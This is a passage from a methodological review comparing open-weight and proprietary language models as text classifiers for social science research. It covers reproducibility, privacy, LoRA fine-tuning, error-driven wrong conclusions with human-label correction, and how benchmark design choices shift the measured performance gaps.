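Researchers argued for preferring open models before there was evidence that they perform as well. Spirling (2023), in *Open generative AI models are a way forward for science*, objected that researchers trying to repeat a study done with a proprietary model can't know whether the training data will be the same or whether the company will still support the technology. Ollion, Shen and colleagues (2024) made a related case in *The dangers of using proprietary LLMs for research*, which Stoltz and colleagues cite for the finding that OpenAI's models may change even within a single named version.

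At the time, a researcher who followed this advice often got worse labels. If the loss is now one or two points, the argument is much easier to accept. Stoltz and colleagues recommend starting with small, open models and checking them on hand-labelled examples of the task. They value a computational method mainly because a researcher can rerun it, exactly or with one small change, and see how the result changes. Researchers can't do this if the model changes without notice, but with frozen weights they can rerun the same model and share the copy with anyone who wants to check the work.

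There is good evidence that proprietary models change over time. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, cite a test of recognising prime numbers in which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI no longer offers either of those versions of GPT-3.5. Kumar and colleagues also saw model performance shift over time in their moderation experiments.

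The same problem affects the comparisons in this debate. Hilbig lists the exact file for each laptop model, so anyone can rerun those five, but nobody can be sure of accessing gpt-5.5 as it was in May 2026. Michaelov and colleagues go further, saying that researchers should generally not choose a proprietary model over an open-weight one solely for its reported performance. They accept the proprietary model's score as proof that some system can reach that level.

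### Which benefits need open weights

"Open" covers several benefits, and some of them don't require having the weights. A company could keep its weights secret and still guarantee access to a fixed version. A researcher could use an open-weight model through someone else's server and lose one of the main advantages. The table separates these cases, partly following the framework of Michaelov and colleagues.

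| Benefit | Fixed proprietary version | Open weights, hosted by a company | Open weights, on the researcher's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the same model again later | yes, if access lasts | yes, if the version stays available | yes |
| Ruling out hidden prompts and filters | no | depends on the host | yes |
| Seeing the probability of every label | rarely | depends on the host | yes |
| Keeping the texts private from outside companies | no | no | yes |
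| Checking whether test texts were in the training data | no | only if the developer published the data | only if the developer published the data |

Proprietary models could in principle also offer reproducibility, the benefit that advocates of open weights mention most. Michaelov and colleagues say that a provider could largely achieve this by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period and giving credible assurances of both. They know of no provider that does all this. Open weights are therefore the practical solution today, but they could lose much of this advantage if providers changed their policies.

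Having the weights does not guarantee identical results either, because the hardware, the software version and the precision of the stored numbers can all affect a model's output. A developer can also withdraw or replace a model, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to save a copy and record where and when they downloaded it.

Publishing the labels is a simpler safeguard for many studies. Other researchers can then repeat the statistical analysis and check a sample of the labels by hand, whatever model produced them. Social scientists have long accepted this for human coding, since nobody can exactly repeat the original coders' work. But researchers still need the model to apply the same measure to new texts or to see how a different definition would change the results.

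Hidden prompts and filters matter less to someone who only wants correct labels than to someone studying the model. If the whole service stayed fixed, a researcher could validate it against gold labels and ignore what happens inside. The Azure filter in the Bluesky study is a problem mainly because Chou and colleagues wanted to compare models. It would also be a problem if Microsoft changed the filter halfway through a project.

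Inspection is useful in classification mainly because it gives access to probabilities, which a researcher can use to find the texts a model classifies with low confidence and send them to a human. Written confidence ratings, like those Ibrahim and Zaki requested, are a weaker substitute because, Michaelov and colleagues warn, they have no guaranteed relationship to the probabilities the model computes. Some proprietary services return probabilities for the output they generate, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no current service that returns them for whichever label the user chooses.

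Fixing a proprietary model's version does not provide the privacy that an open-weight model can. Stoltz and colleagues note that OpenAI does not train on data sent through its programming interface unless the customer agrees, but that it keeps deleted prompts for 30 days. That may be acceptable for public tweets, but not for interviews or medical records if the data agreement forbids sending them to a third party. Running an open-weight model on a rented server can break the same rule. Chou and colleagues present their results as support for private moderation on consumer hardware, yet they ran gpt-oss-20b through Amazon's cloud. The model is small enough to run locally, but Hilbig's laptop test is more direct evidence for local use.

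When data can't be sent to an outside provider, the size of the proprietary lead hardly matters, because the realistic alternatives to an open-weight model are hand coding or a locally trained classifier. Researchers need to know whether a model that fits on their hardware is accurate enough. A 32 GB laptop may be enough for many of Hilbig's tasks. Matching the best scores on the citation task would take something more like a university computing cluster, where machines with 128 to 512 GB of memory are common, according to Stoltz and colleagues.

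## The view that labelled examples matter more than the choice of model

Some researchers think that someone with a few hundred or a few thousand labelled texts gains more by training a model on them than by switching from an open-weight model to a proprietary one. They therefore consider it a mistake to compare prompted models only with one another. A related argument is that researchers need human labels in any case, because even an accurate model can lead them to a false conclusion.

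### Two tasks on news tweets

Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?*, tested the idea on tweets from about 360 American news organisations. The two yes/no tasks were to decide whether a tweet was about US politics and whether it contained an "exemplar", a term from communication research for a person mentioned in relation to a news story. Three research assistants labelled 1,000 tweets for each task, and an expert settled their disagreements. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.86 for politics and 0.84 for exemplars.

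The researchers trained and tested a DistilBERT classifier by five-fold cross-validation. They split the tweets into fifths and tested on each fifth in turn, each time training a new version of the classifier on the other four fifths, about 800 tweets. They also prompted GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and scored them on a fixed sample of 200 tweets per task.

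DistilBERT did best on both tasks. GPT-4 matched it on politics, but no prompted model came close to it on exemplars. In one condition, GPT-4 found only about one in ten of the tweets that contained an exemplar (a recall of 0.1). Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues conclude that researchers don't have to give up accuracy to use open models, because the most accurate classifier was a small, free model that runs on their own hardware.

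The recall of 0.1 is weaker evidence against GPT-4 than it seems, because it came from a zero-shot prompt that named the classes without defining them. In everyday English an exemplar is an ideal example of something, so GPT-4 may well have used the wrong meaning. Prompts with a definition generally did better on this task, but only slightly.

Labelled examples can convey rules that a prompt leaves out, even when the prompt includes a definition. The codebook for these tweets counted international news as non-political, but the printed example of a custom prompt for the politics task defines political content without that exception. A model that followed this prompt would label a tweet about an Israeli election as political and be marked wrong, whereas DistilBERT could learn the exception from the labelled examples. Few of the tweets concerned international news, so this omission accounts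 for little of the difference in scores.

Labels alone were not sufficient either. A second classifier was trained on the same tweets but used GloVe, an older technique that represents each word by the same numbers in every context. It did notably worse on politics, so DistilBERT's advantage came partly from its pretraining.

### Fifteen systematic reviews

*Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (Proboszcz and Cichosz, 2026) reports a larger test. It uses 15 datasets of experts' decisions to keep or reject abstracts for systematic reviews of different groups of drugs. A systematic review collects all the good studies on a medical question, and someone has to read thousands of abstracts to find them. The datasets contain 284 to 2,745 abstracts each, and the experts kept between 2% and 35% of them.

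The main score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and so doesn't depend on a single cut-off. Ranking the abstracts at random would give an area of about 0.19 on average.

| Classifier | Use of labelled abstracts | Average area |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, tuned | training | 0.556 |
| SciDeBERTa-v2 | training | 0.531 |
| Random forest, default settings | training | 0.513 |
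| Naïve Bayes | training | 0.499 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | three examples in the prompt | 0.495 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | three examples in the prompt | 0.485 |
| DeBERTa | training | 0.474 |
| Gemma 2 9B | three examples in the prompt | 0.469 |
| Mistral 7B | three examples in the prompt | 0.456 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | three examples in the prompt | 0.439 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | three examples in the prompt | 0.335 |

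The random forest and naïve Bayes classifiers are decades-old methods that use only how often each word occurs in an abstract. Both beat every language model on average, although the margin for naïve Bayes was too small to matter. DeBERTa and SciDeBERTa-v2 are encoder classifiers, and DeBERTa scored lower than both Llama models. A trained classifier scored highest on 13 of the 15 datasets.

The prompted models were also at a disadvantage because the prompt asked only whether an abstract described a high-quality article on the topic, while the experts rejected many abstracts for reasons such as the wrong population or study design. A trained classifier could learn something about these criteria from several hundred of the experts' decisions. A prompt that included them might have narrowed the gap, but the experiment didn't test one.

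Proboszcz and Cichosz write that the commercial models did not differ significantly from most of the open-weight ones. This is weak evidence of parity. GPT-4.1 mini scored 12 points below the weakest open-weight model, and below the smaller GPT-4.1 nano on all 15 datasets. The paper doesn't explain this anomaly. Neither GPT model was an OpenAI flagship, and the researchers chose the prompt and settings by testing them on the open-weight models.

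The study's four open-weight models averaged 0.363 with no examples in the prompt and 0.476 with three labelled abstracts. That gain of 11 points is almost three times the gap between the best and worst of the four models. But the examples helped only when a program picked them from the training data for their similarity to the abstract being classified. Three randomly chosen examples gave 0.357, no better than using none. A researcher who wants this gain therefore needs a large pool of labelled texts, much as they would to train a classifier.

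This may also explain why Alizadeh and colleagues gained so little from few-shot prompts. They put the same two worked examples per class into every prompt. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 improved on six tasks and got worse on five, while the older Llama-1 improved on four and got worse on seven.

### Where prompting has overtaken RoBERTa

These two tests did not use the best models of 2026. Ibrahim and Zaki provide a harder test of the view, because they report the scores of their 19 language models alongside the 2023 scores of RoBERTa-large classifiers that Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned.

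| Task | Random guessing | RoBERTa, fine-tuned (2023) | Best prompted model (2026) | RoBERTa's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 33.3 | 71.6 | 31.4 | 40.2 |
| Emotion | 16.7 | 71.6 | 61.9 | 9.7 |
| Politeness | 33.3 | 75.8 | 67.8 | 8.0 |
| Figurative language | 25.0 | 99.2 | 92.5 | 6.7 |
| Humor | 49.5 | 73.1 | 69.3 | 3.8 |
| Implicit hate speech | 16.7 | 62.5 | 59.7 | 2.8 |
| Ideology of documents | 33.3 | 85.1 | 82.6 | 2.5 |
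| Power | 49.5 | 72.7 | 71.1 | 1.6 |
| Toxicity prediction | 50.0 | 64.6 | 63.0 | 1.6 |
| Ideology of short texts | 33.3 | 64.8 | 65.3 | −0.5 |
| Misinformation | 50.0 | 81.6 | 83.9 | −2.3 |
| Persuasion in short texts | 14.3 | 52.0 | 72.4 | −20.4 |
| Discourse acts | 14.3 | 49.6 | 71.1 | −21.5 |
| Semantic change | 50.0 | 62.3 | 84.9 | −22.6 |
| Stance | 33.3 | 36.1 | 75.8 | −39.7 |
| Persuasion in conversations | 50.0 | 33.3 | 75.0 | −41.7 |
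| Indian English dialect | 3.3 | 3.0 | 59.8 | −56.8 |

(Scores are macro-F1 × 100.)

RoBERTa scores higher than prompting on nine of the 17 tasks, but differences below about three points are too small to show which is better. If those tasks are counted as ties, RoBERTa is better on five, prompting is better on six, and six are tied.

But on three of those six, the training seems to have failed. RoBERTa is below random guessing on dialect and on persuasion in conversations, and barely above it on stance. Its 33.3 on persuasion in conversations is exactly the score a program would get by giving every text in a balanced two-class set the same label. A researcher would notice this on the first held-out texts and change the settings or collect more labels. These three results are therefore evidence that training can fail, but not that prompting beats a working classifier. Without them, RoBERTa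 averages 70.5 and the best prompted models average 69.8.

The comparison also favours the prompted models because it takes the best one for each task. On its own, Gemini 3.8 Flash beats RoBERTa on seven tasks and loses on ten.

Still, prompted models have improved a lot. In 2023, zero-shot GPT-4 beat RoBERTa on only three of the 17 tasks: dialect, stance and persuasion in short texts. The clearest gains since then are on semantic change, where GPT-4 scored 21.2 and the best model now scores 84.9, and on discourse acts, where the score rose from 16.7 to 71.1. Some of the improvement may come from better formatting rather than better judgement. GPT-4's 21.2 on semantic change is far below the 50 expected from guessing, which suggests that many of its answers were unusable.

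These scores support the claim that training matters more than the choice between open-weight and proprietary models. Replacing the best prompted model with the best open-weight one changes whether training or prompting scores higher on only one task, the ideology of short texts, where all three scores are within a point of each other. RoBERTa and the best prompted model differ by a median of 8.0 points, in either direction, while the best proprietary and open-weight models differ by a median of 4.4 on the same tasks. But RoBERTa scores higher than the best prompted model on only about half the tasks, so a researcher can't assume that a trained classifier will score higher.

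### What a classifier learns from its labels

A trained classifier's training and test texts usually come from the same source and are labelled by the same annotators, so it can exploit patterns that have little to do with the concept being measured. This advantage may not last outside the test.

In *Open, Closed, or Small Language Models for Text Classification?*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested how well models could infer which of five Canadian party labels applied to a Twitter user from that user's tweets alone. RoBERTa, trained on about 2,000 labelled users, clearly outperformed the prompted models, with an F1 of 0.82 compared with 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 0.56 for Llama 2 70B.

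A political scientist then read the tweets of 180 users whose party only one of the two models, RoBERTa or GPT-3.5, had identified correctly. The expert identified the correct party for only 76 of them and could not name any party for 54. Agreement with the expert, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.33 for GPT-3.5 and only 0.07 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa had evidently learned something that a knowledgeable reader doesn't see in the text, perhaps which hashtags each party's supporters used during that campaign. Such a pattern raises the score and is legitimate for labelling more tweets from the same campaign, but it would probably fail at the next election.

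Detecting false news gave the opposite result. On a dataset drawn from 15 fact-checking websites, RoBERTa had an F1 of 0.22 and GPT-3.5 had 0.44. Yu and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's low score to the variety of the material, because it did much better on a dataset from a single website. The 900 training examples apparently contained too few repeated patterns for it to learn from.

The Canadian scores only partly support this view. RoBERTa led GPT-3.5 by 7 points, but GPT-3.5 led Llama 2 70B by 20, so a researcher without labelled examples in 2023 had good reason to care which model to prompt.

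### How low-rank fine-tuning works

Researchers can also combine the two approaches by training a large language model on their labels. Updating all the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters takes a cluster of expensive processors. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added weights.

Alizadeh and colleagues used it on Llama-1, Llama-2 and FLAN-T5 XL, an open-weight model from Google. They first turned each labelled text into a training example consisting of the zero-shot prompt with its coding instructions, followed by the text and the correct answer. For FLAN-T5, the answer was a single letter, such as A for "relevant". They compressed each of the model's weights from 32 bits to 4 so that the model would fit in memory, and froze the weights.

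Next they added the trainable part. A layer of the model multiplies its input *x* by a large matrix of weights *W*. LoRA adds a second path through two thin matrices, *A* and *B*:

output = *Wx* + (α / *r*) × *B*(*Ax*)

Here *A* reduces the input to *r* numbers and *B* expands them back to full size. Alizadeh and colleagues set *r* to 16 and α to 32, so the model adds twice the result of the second path to its usual output. If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million weights, while *A* and *B* together contain 262,144, or one for every 256 in *W*. *B* normally starts as all zeros, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before.

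During training, the model assigns a probability to the correct answer for each example, and the training program adjusts *A* and *B* to raise that probability. Alizadeh and colleagues made one adjustment for every eight examples and went through the training set three times, so 250 labelled texts gave about 94 adjustments. The small number of trainable weights helps because it makes the model less able to memorise such a small set. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 still needed three processors with 80 GB of memory each, while the 13-billion-parameter version needed one.

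Users can fine-tune a proprietary model only if its owner sells fine-tuning as a service. To fine-tune GPT-3.5, the researchers uploaded their examples to OpenAI, which trained the model without disclosing how. Training on 100 examples cost $1.20.

### Results of fine-tuning both kinds of model

Fine-tuning helped both GPT-3.5 and the open-weight models in this experiment, but it helped GPT-3.5 more. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by an average of 15.7 points with 50 labelled texts and 19.1 points with 100, while FLAN-T5 XL's rose by 7.7 and 12.4 points. Llama-1 at first got worse on some tasks but recovered with about 250 texts. With that many, both open-weight models came close to the accuracy GPT-3.5 had without fine-tuning. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore recommend 50 labelled texts for GPT-3.5 and 250 for an open-weight model.

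The fine-tuned open-weight models matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3.5 and even zero-shot GPT-4, but they stayed behind fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Supporters of the view can point out that a few hundred labels were enough to make up for choosing the weaker model, but this held only when the proprietary model had none. When both were fine-tuned on the same labels, the proprietary model was still ahead, which counts against the view.

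Yu and colleagues also report that a fine-tuned open-weight model beat a proprietary one. They used LoRA to train Llama 2 70B to find names in text, a task that involves labelling words rather than whole texts. Its F1 on a standard news dataset was 0.88, compared with 0.80 for GPT-3.5. But they only prompted GPT-3.5, so this too compares a model trained on labelled examples with one that saw at most a few. RoBERTa scored 0.94 on the same data and cost about $6 to train, compared with $225 for Llama.

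More recently, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Single and Multi-Task Text Classification Through Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3 70B on more than 11,000 labelled texts per dataset. The resulting model outperformed RoBERTa-large at tasks such as sorting newsgroup posts into 20 topics and short requests into 60 intents. The choice of model therefore matters even among models trained on the same labels. Zhao and colleagues only prompted GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so their results don't settle how open-weight models compare with a fine-tuned proprietary model.

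A 2025 study by Chae and Davidson fine-tuned both open-weight and proprietary models, according to the literature review in Proboszcz and Cichosz. Its open-weight models included Llama 3 70B, but the only OpenAI models it fine-tuned were two versions of GPT-3, and it only prompted GPT-4o. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are several generations old, so neither this study nor that of Alizadeh and colleagues can establish whether the best open-weight or proprietary models of 2026 would perform better after fine-tuning.

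### Whether a few points of F1 change a finding

Social scientists usually label texts to answer a question, such as whether Conservative manifestos are more right-wing on economics than Labour ones. A slightly better model is worth having only if it makes the answer more reliable.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 annotation tasks from social science and formed 2,361 hypotheses, each about a difference between two groups of texts. They tested every hypothesis with the gold labels and again with labels from each of 18 models, using several prompts per task. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a statistically significant difference where the gold labels showed none, missed one that the gold labels showed, or reversed its direction.

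| Source of labels | Weights | Wrong conclusions | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | proprietary | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | open | 31.5% | 26.3% | 32.4% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | open | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | proprietary | 33.1% | 28.7% | 32.1% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | open | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% |
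| Llama 3.2 1B | open | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| Random labels | – | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% |

(The column of wrong conclusions gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference.)

The strongest models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases. The smallest did so in about half, which is hardly better than random labels. Open-weight and proprietary models barely differed at the top, where GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B were 0.4 points apart. Both models date from 2024, so the 31% may not hold for current models.

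An accurate model can give a misleading result, because the result depends on where its errors fall. Suppose a researcher compares 500 texts from each of two parties, and 30% of each party's texts are truly about the economy. Model C correctly identifies all of these but also wrongly flags a tenth of the other texts from one party, perhaps because that party mentions taxes in other contexts. The estimated shares are then 37% for that party and 30% for the other, a statistically significant difference (*p* ≈ 0.02) even though the true shares are equal. Model D also identifies every economy text but wrongly flags a tenth of the other texts from both parties. Its estimated shares are 37% for each, so the researcher correctly finds no difference. Model C nevertheless has the higher F1, at 0.94 compared with 0.90 for Model D.

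Errors like C's seem to be common. For several models and tasks, Baumann and colleagues found more wrong conclusions than randomly placed errors would cause at the same F1. On one task, a set of labels with an F1 of 0.93 led to wrong conclusions half the time.

They also ran a regression to see what predicts a wrong conclusion. F1 accounted for 7.7% of the variance that the regression explained, compared with 20.8% for the task and 56.6% for whether the analysis had found a significant difference. Prompt wording accounted for less than 1%. All the factors together explained only 15.4% of the total variance, so F1's share of the total is about 1.2%.

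Accuracy still matters. On every task, wrong conclusions became less frequent as F1 rose, though on some the relationship was very weak. The rate of wrong conclusions typically exceeded 40% where F1 was below 0.5. Moving from a model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion clearly helps. But a lead of one or two points, like the one Hilbig found for the best commercial models over the best laptop models, is unlikely to change whether a study reaches the right conclusion, unless the result is close to the significance threshold. Near that threshold, false differences appeared in up to about 70% of cases.

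Even when GPT-4o's labels correctly identified a difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by an average of 40%.

### Correcting the result with human labels

Human labels can repair some of this damage. In the example above, the researcher could draw 100 texts at random from the party whose share model C overestimates and label them by hand. On average, C's share in such a sample would be seven points above the human share. Subtracting seven points from C's 37% gives the true 30% and removes the false difference.

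Baumann and colleagues tested two refined versions of this idea. Design-based supervised learning uses a sample of human labels with known selection probabilities to correct the model's labels, and it works even if the model is badly biased. In confidence-driven inference, humans label more of the texts the model is likely to get wrong, and the calculation adjusts for this uneven sampling. With as few as 100 human labels, confidence-driven inference reduced false differences to the intended 5%. Without correction, they occurred in 30 to 38% of cases, even when human labels replaced the model's where available.

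Correction makes real differences harder to detect. In the example, the estimate of C's seven-point bias has a standard error of about 2.6 points when it is based on 100 texts, so a real difference of three or four points between the parties could easily go undetected. In the experiments, correction raised the share of missed or reversed differences by up to 60 percentage points. A researcher who wants to announce a new effect should probably still correct the labels, while someone screening many possible effects for later study might prefer the uncorrected ones.

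Using human labels alone often worked best. With 1,000 labels, this approach led to the wrong conclusion in about 20% of cases, fewer on average than any method that used a language model. With 100 labels, it produced false differences about 10% of the time.

However, the experiment's design favored human labels. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed and treated the remaining labels as free of error. They also judged every method against the result for the complete dataset. The human sample could make up as much as 70% of that dataset, and a sample that large tends to give the same result as the whole. A researcher who has labels for only 1,000 of a million texts lacks this advantage, and may need the model's labels to study small subgroups or rare events.

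Human labels also helped in choosing a model. Picking the model that did best on the labelled sample reduced wrong conclusions by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. That is ten times the difference between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, although GPT-4o was the best choice in 49% of cases.

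## How the design of a comparison changes the gap it finds

The best commercial models led the best laptop models by 1.5 points in Hilbig's benchmark, while the best proprietary models led the best open-weight ones by 5.5 points in Ibrahim and Zaki's. Much of this difference comes from which models each study tested. Other choices, such as how to count refusals or whether a model may reason before it answers, also change the gap. But the unequal settings in Hilbig's study mostly favoured the commercial models, so they can't explain why its gap is smaller.

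### Which models take part

Gemma 4 31B, the best of Hilbig's laptop models, is the only model that appears in both benchmarks, so it can serve as a common reference. The table shows each proprietary model's lead over it in mean F1, in points. Where the two studies used different versions of a model, the row lists both.

| Proprietary model | Lead over Gemma in May 2026 (34 tasks) | Lead over Gemma in September 2026 (18 tasks) |
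|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cheapest (gpt-5.4-nano; GPT-5.6 Luna) | −1.6 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet (4.6; 5) | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI's best (gpt-5.5; GPT-5.6 Sol) | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | not tested | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | not tested | 8.0 |

Hilbig did not test the two proprietary models with the largest leads. If Ibrahim and Zaki had tested only Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna of the proprietary models, the proprietary lead over their nine open-weight models would have been 2.2 points instead of 5.5.

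That calculation is still unfair to the proprietary side, because several of those nine models are far too large for a laptop. A closer match compares Gemma alone with the best performer on each task among four kinds of model that both studies tested: a Claude Sonnet, OpenAI's best, OpenAI's cheapest and a DeepSeek model. (DeepSeek's weights are open, but Hilbig counts it among the paid services.) Gemma trails by 4.0 points on Hilbig's tasks and by 6.3 on Ibrahim and Zaki's. That 2.3-point difference between the studies is smaller than the 4.0-point difference between their published scores.

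OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the sizes of their proprietary models secret, so studies can't match those models with open-weight ones by size, which would seem fairer still. Price is a rough substitute. Among Ibrahim and Zaki's models that cost less than $0.50 per 1,000 texts, the best proprietary one, GPT-5.6 Luna, averages 57.9, and the best open-weight one, Gemma 4 31B, averages 57.8 at less than half the price. A study limited to these cheaper models would have reported a tie. The proprietary lead comes from more expensive models, and none of the open-weight models were in that price range. The most expensive open-weight model, Mistral Medium 3.5, cost less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

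Comparing models of unequal size can also make a result more convincing. Chou and colleagues compared open-weight models that fit on one consumer graphics card with flagships such as GPT-5 and still found overlapping scores.

Researchers can choose weak competitors for a comparison or run good ones badly. Stoltz and colleagues cite a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than older numerical methods. Sixty of those papers understated the older methods' performance. The researchers behind the two benchmarks here had no product to promote, so they are unlikely to have chosen weak models deliberately, but a laptop's memory or a researcher's budget also determines which models are included.

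### Picking the best of several scores

Both headline figures use the best model on each task, chosen after scoring, so luck inflates them more when there are more candidates. Suppose *k* equally good models have independent measurement errors with standard deviation σ. The highest measured score then exceeds the true score by σ × *e*(*k*) on average, where *e*(*k*) is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for three models, 1.03 for four, 1.16 for five, 1.42 for eight, 1.49 for nine and 1.54 for ten. If every model on both sides is equally good, the side with more candidates still appears to lead:

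apparent gap = σ × (*e*(proprietary models) − *e*(open-weight models))

If every model has a true accuracy of 0.60, the standard error of its measured accuracy on 500 texts is about 2.2 percentage points. With independent errors, the best score would on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy among ten proprietary models, and 1.42 among eight equally good open-weight models. The best proprietary model would therefore appear to lead by 2.2 × (1.54 − 1.42), or about 0.3 points.

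| Proprietary or commercial models | Open-weight or laptop models | Apparent gap between equals, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 5 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 9 | −1.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.4 |

These figures are upper limits, because real models tend to fail on the same difficult texts. Shared errors move all the scores together, so they don't affect which one is highest. If each pair of models differs in correctness on 15% of the texts, σ for the errors they don't share is about 1.2 points, and every figure in the table falls by almost half.

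The second row has the numbers of models in Ibrahim and Zaki's study and the third has those in Hilbig's, so luck in selecting the best models explains almost none of the difference between the two studies. Luck matters more when one group has many more models than the other. When only OpenAI's three proprietary models are compared with the nine open-weight ones, the measured lead is 1.5 points, and the true lead could be almost twice that.

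### Reasoning mode

Hilbig set gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.4-nano to medium reasoning effort and switched reasoning off for the laptop models and DeepSeek V4 Pro. This may have given the OpenAI models only a small advantage, because reasoning often does little for classification. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compared seven reasoning strategies on ten models and five datasets and found no general benefit. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), models with reasoning switched on did worse than the same models without it in 36 to 57% of cases on simpler sentiment tasks, and in 14% on recognising emotions.

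Reasoning also brought little or no gain in tests of models like Hilbig's. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) used Gemma 4, Qwen 3 and Ministral 3 to predict how individuals would answer survey questions. Reasoning changed accuracy by two points at most and made the models 3 to 21 times slower. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) had Qwen3 models assign diagnosis codes to descriptions of tumours. Reasoning often lowered their accuracy and took more than 100 times as long. Hilbig's laptop models would therefore probably have gained little from reasoning.

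Larger models may gain more from reasoning. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test of sorting astronomical events into five classes, found that reasoning added 7 to 12 points for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the open-weight Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters. The inputs included more than text, so the gain may be a different size for tweets or speeches. If larger models do gain more, letting some models reason more than others is a bigger problem when the models are large, as with Kimi K2.6, which Ibrahim and Zaki had to run with reasoning off.

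### Output format and wording of the prompt

Hilbig's commercial models also had help with the format of their answers. OpenAI's service accepted only output that matched a declared structure, and Anthropic's required Claude to fill in set fields. The laptop models had only an instruction in the prompt to use the right format.

Ibrahim and Zaki measured the effect of such a constraint by rerunning Gemini 3.8 Flash on all 18 tasks with the allowed labels built into the required output. Average macro-F1 rose by 1.3 points, or by 0.7 when one task with 114 possible labels is excluded. They tested only one model, and some of the change may be random, but 0.7 points is almost half of Hilbig's 1.5-point gap. Giving all the models the same constraint might have brought the laptop models noticeably closer.

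Small changes in wording can matter just as much. In Ibrahim and Zaki's check on three tasks, the line asking for a confidence rating barely changed median accuracy but had large effects on some models. It moved accuracy up or down by an average of 3.4 points for the open-weight models and 1.4 for the proprietary ones. On implicit hate speech, GLM 5.3 gained 11.4 points and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 6.2. A single prompt therefore measures an open-weight model less reliably than a proprietary one, and testing several wordings would probably help more than adding texts.

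Who writes the prompt could also affect the gap. Chou and colleagues had GPT-5 write the template they used for all seven models. The template may suit GPT-5 better than the others, though any advantage should be small because it asks for a "yes" or "no".

### Quantization and hosting

Quantization saves memory by storing a model's weights less precisely. A common method divides the weights into small blocks, keeps one scaling factor per block and rounds each weight to a whole-number multiple of that factor. Four bits allow 16 different multiples. If the factor is 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 2 × 0.1, or 0.2. Gemma 4 31B needs about 62 GB at 16 bits per weight, nearly twice the memory of Hilbig's laptop, but only about 16 GB at 4 bits.

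Hilbig ran at least four of the five laptop models in Q4_K_M, a format that rounds a model's weights to about 4 bits each. Rounding could only have hurt the laptop models' results, but probably not by much. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) tested the same format on Clef, a decision model with 27 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 0.06 points on sorting bank customers' questions into 77 intents and by 0.16 points on a similar task with 150 intents, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. Another 4-bit format, NVFP4, did more damage, lowering the score on a difficult test of logical inference by 2.6 points, so describing a model only as "4-bit" is not adequate.

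Quantization sometimes hurt older models much more. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports typical losses of 1 to 4%, but Llama-2-7B lost 14% on a toxicity task. At very low precision, models can stop formatting their answers correctly before their judgement gets worse. *Attestable Audits* (2025) found that models compressed to 2 bits lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions mainly because more of their responses were invalid. The 4-bit models scored 56.2% and the 8-bit models 57.5%.

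Open-weight models that run on someone else's servers have a less visible version of this problem. Ibrahim and Zaki accessed their models through a marketplace that forwards each request to one of the companies hosting the model. GLM 5.3 had thirty hosts and gpt-oss-120b had twenty, while no proprietary model had more than two. Each host can choose its own software and precision. The study lists the hosts but not the precision each one used, so the open-weight scores average over an unknown mix of configurations. If some hosts compressed the weights heavily, the 5.5-point gap is somewhat too large.

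### Unusable responses and refusals

Leaving unusable responses out of the score favours whichever side produces more of them. Hilbig's main benchmark had too few to matter. In Ibrahim and Zaki's, 2.7% of open-weight responses and 1.5% of proprietary ones were invalid. If accuracy on the remaining texts is about 0.6, counting the invalid responses as errors would lower the average open-weight model's score by 1.6 points and the average proprietary model's by 0.9, widening the gap by about 0.7 points.

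Implicit hate speech accounts for 84% of the invalid open-weight responses. Mistral Medium 3.5 gave 368 invalid responses on that task's 498 texts, so its score there is based only on the 130 texts it labeled in the required form. Scoring invalid responses differently would hardly change the results on the other 17 tasks.

Refusals are harder to classify than formatting errors, because a filter outside the model may produce them. Suppose a test contains 500 threatening posts and the service's filter blocks 250 of them before they reach the model. The model correctly flags 200 of the other 250. Its sensitivity could be any of three figures:

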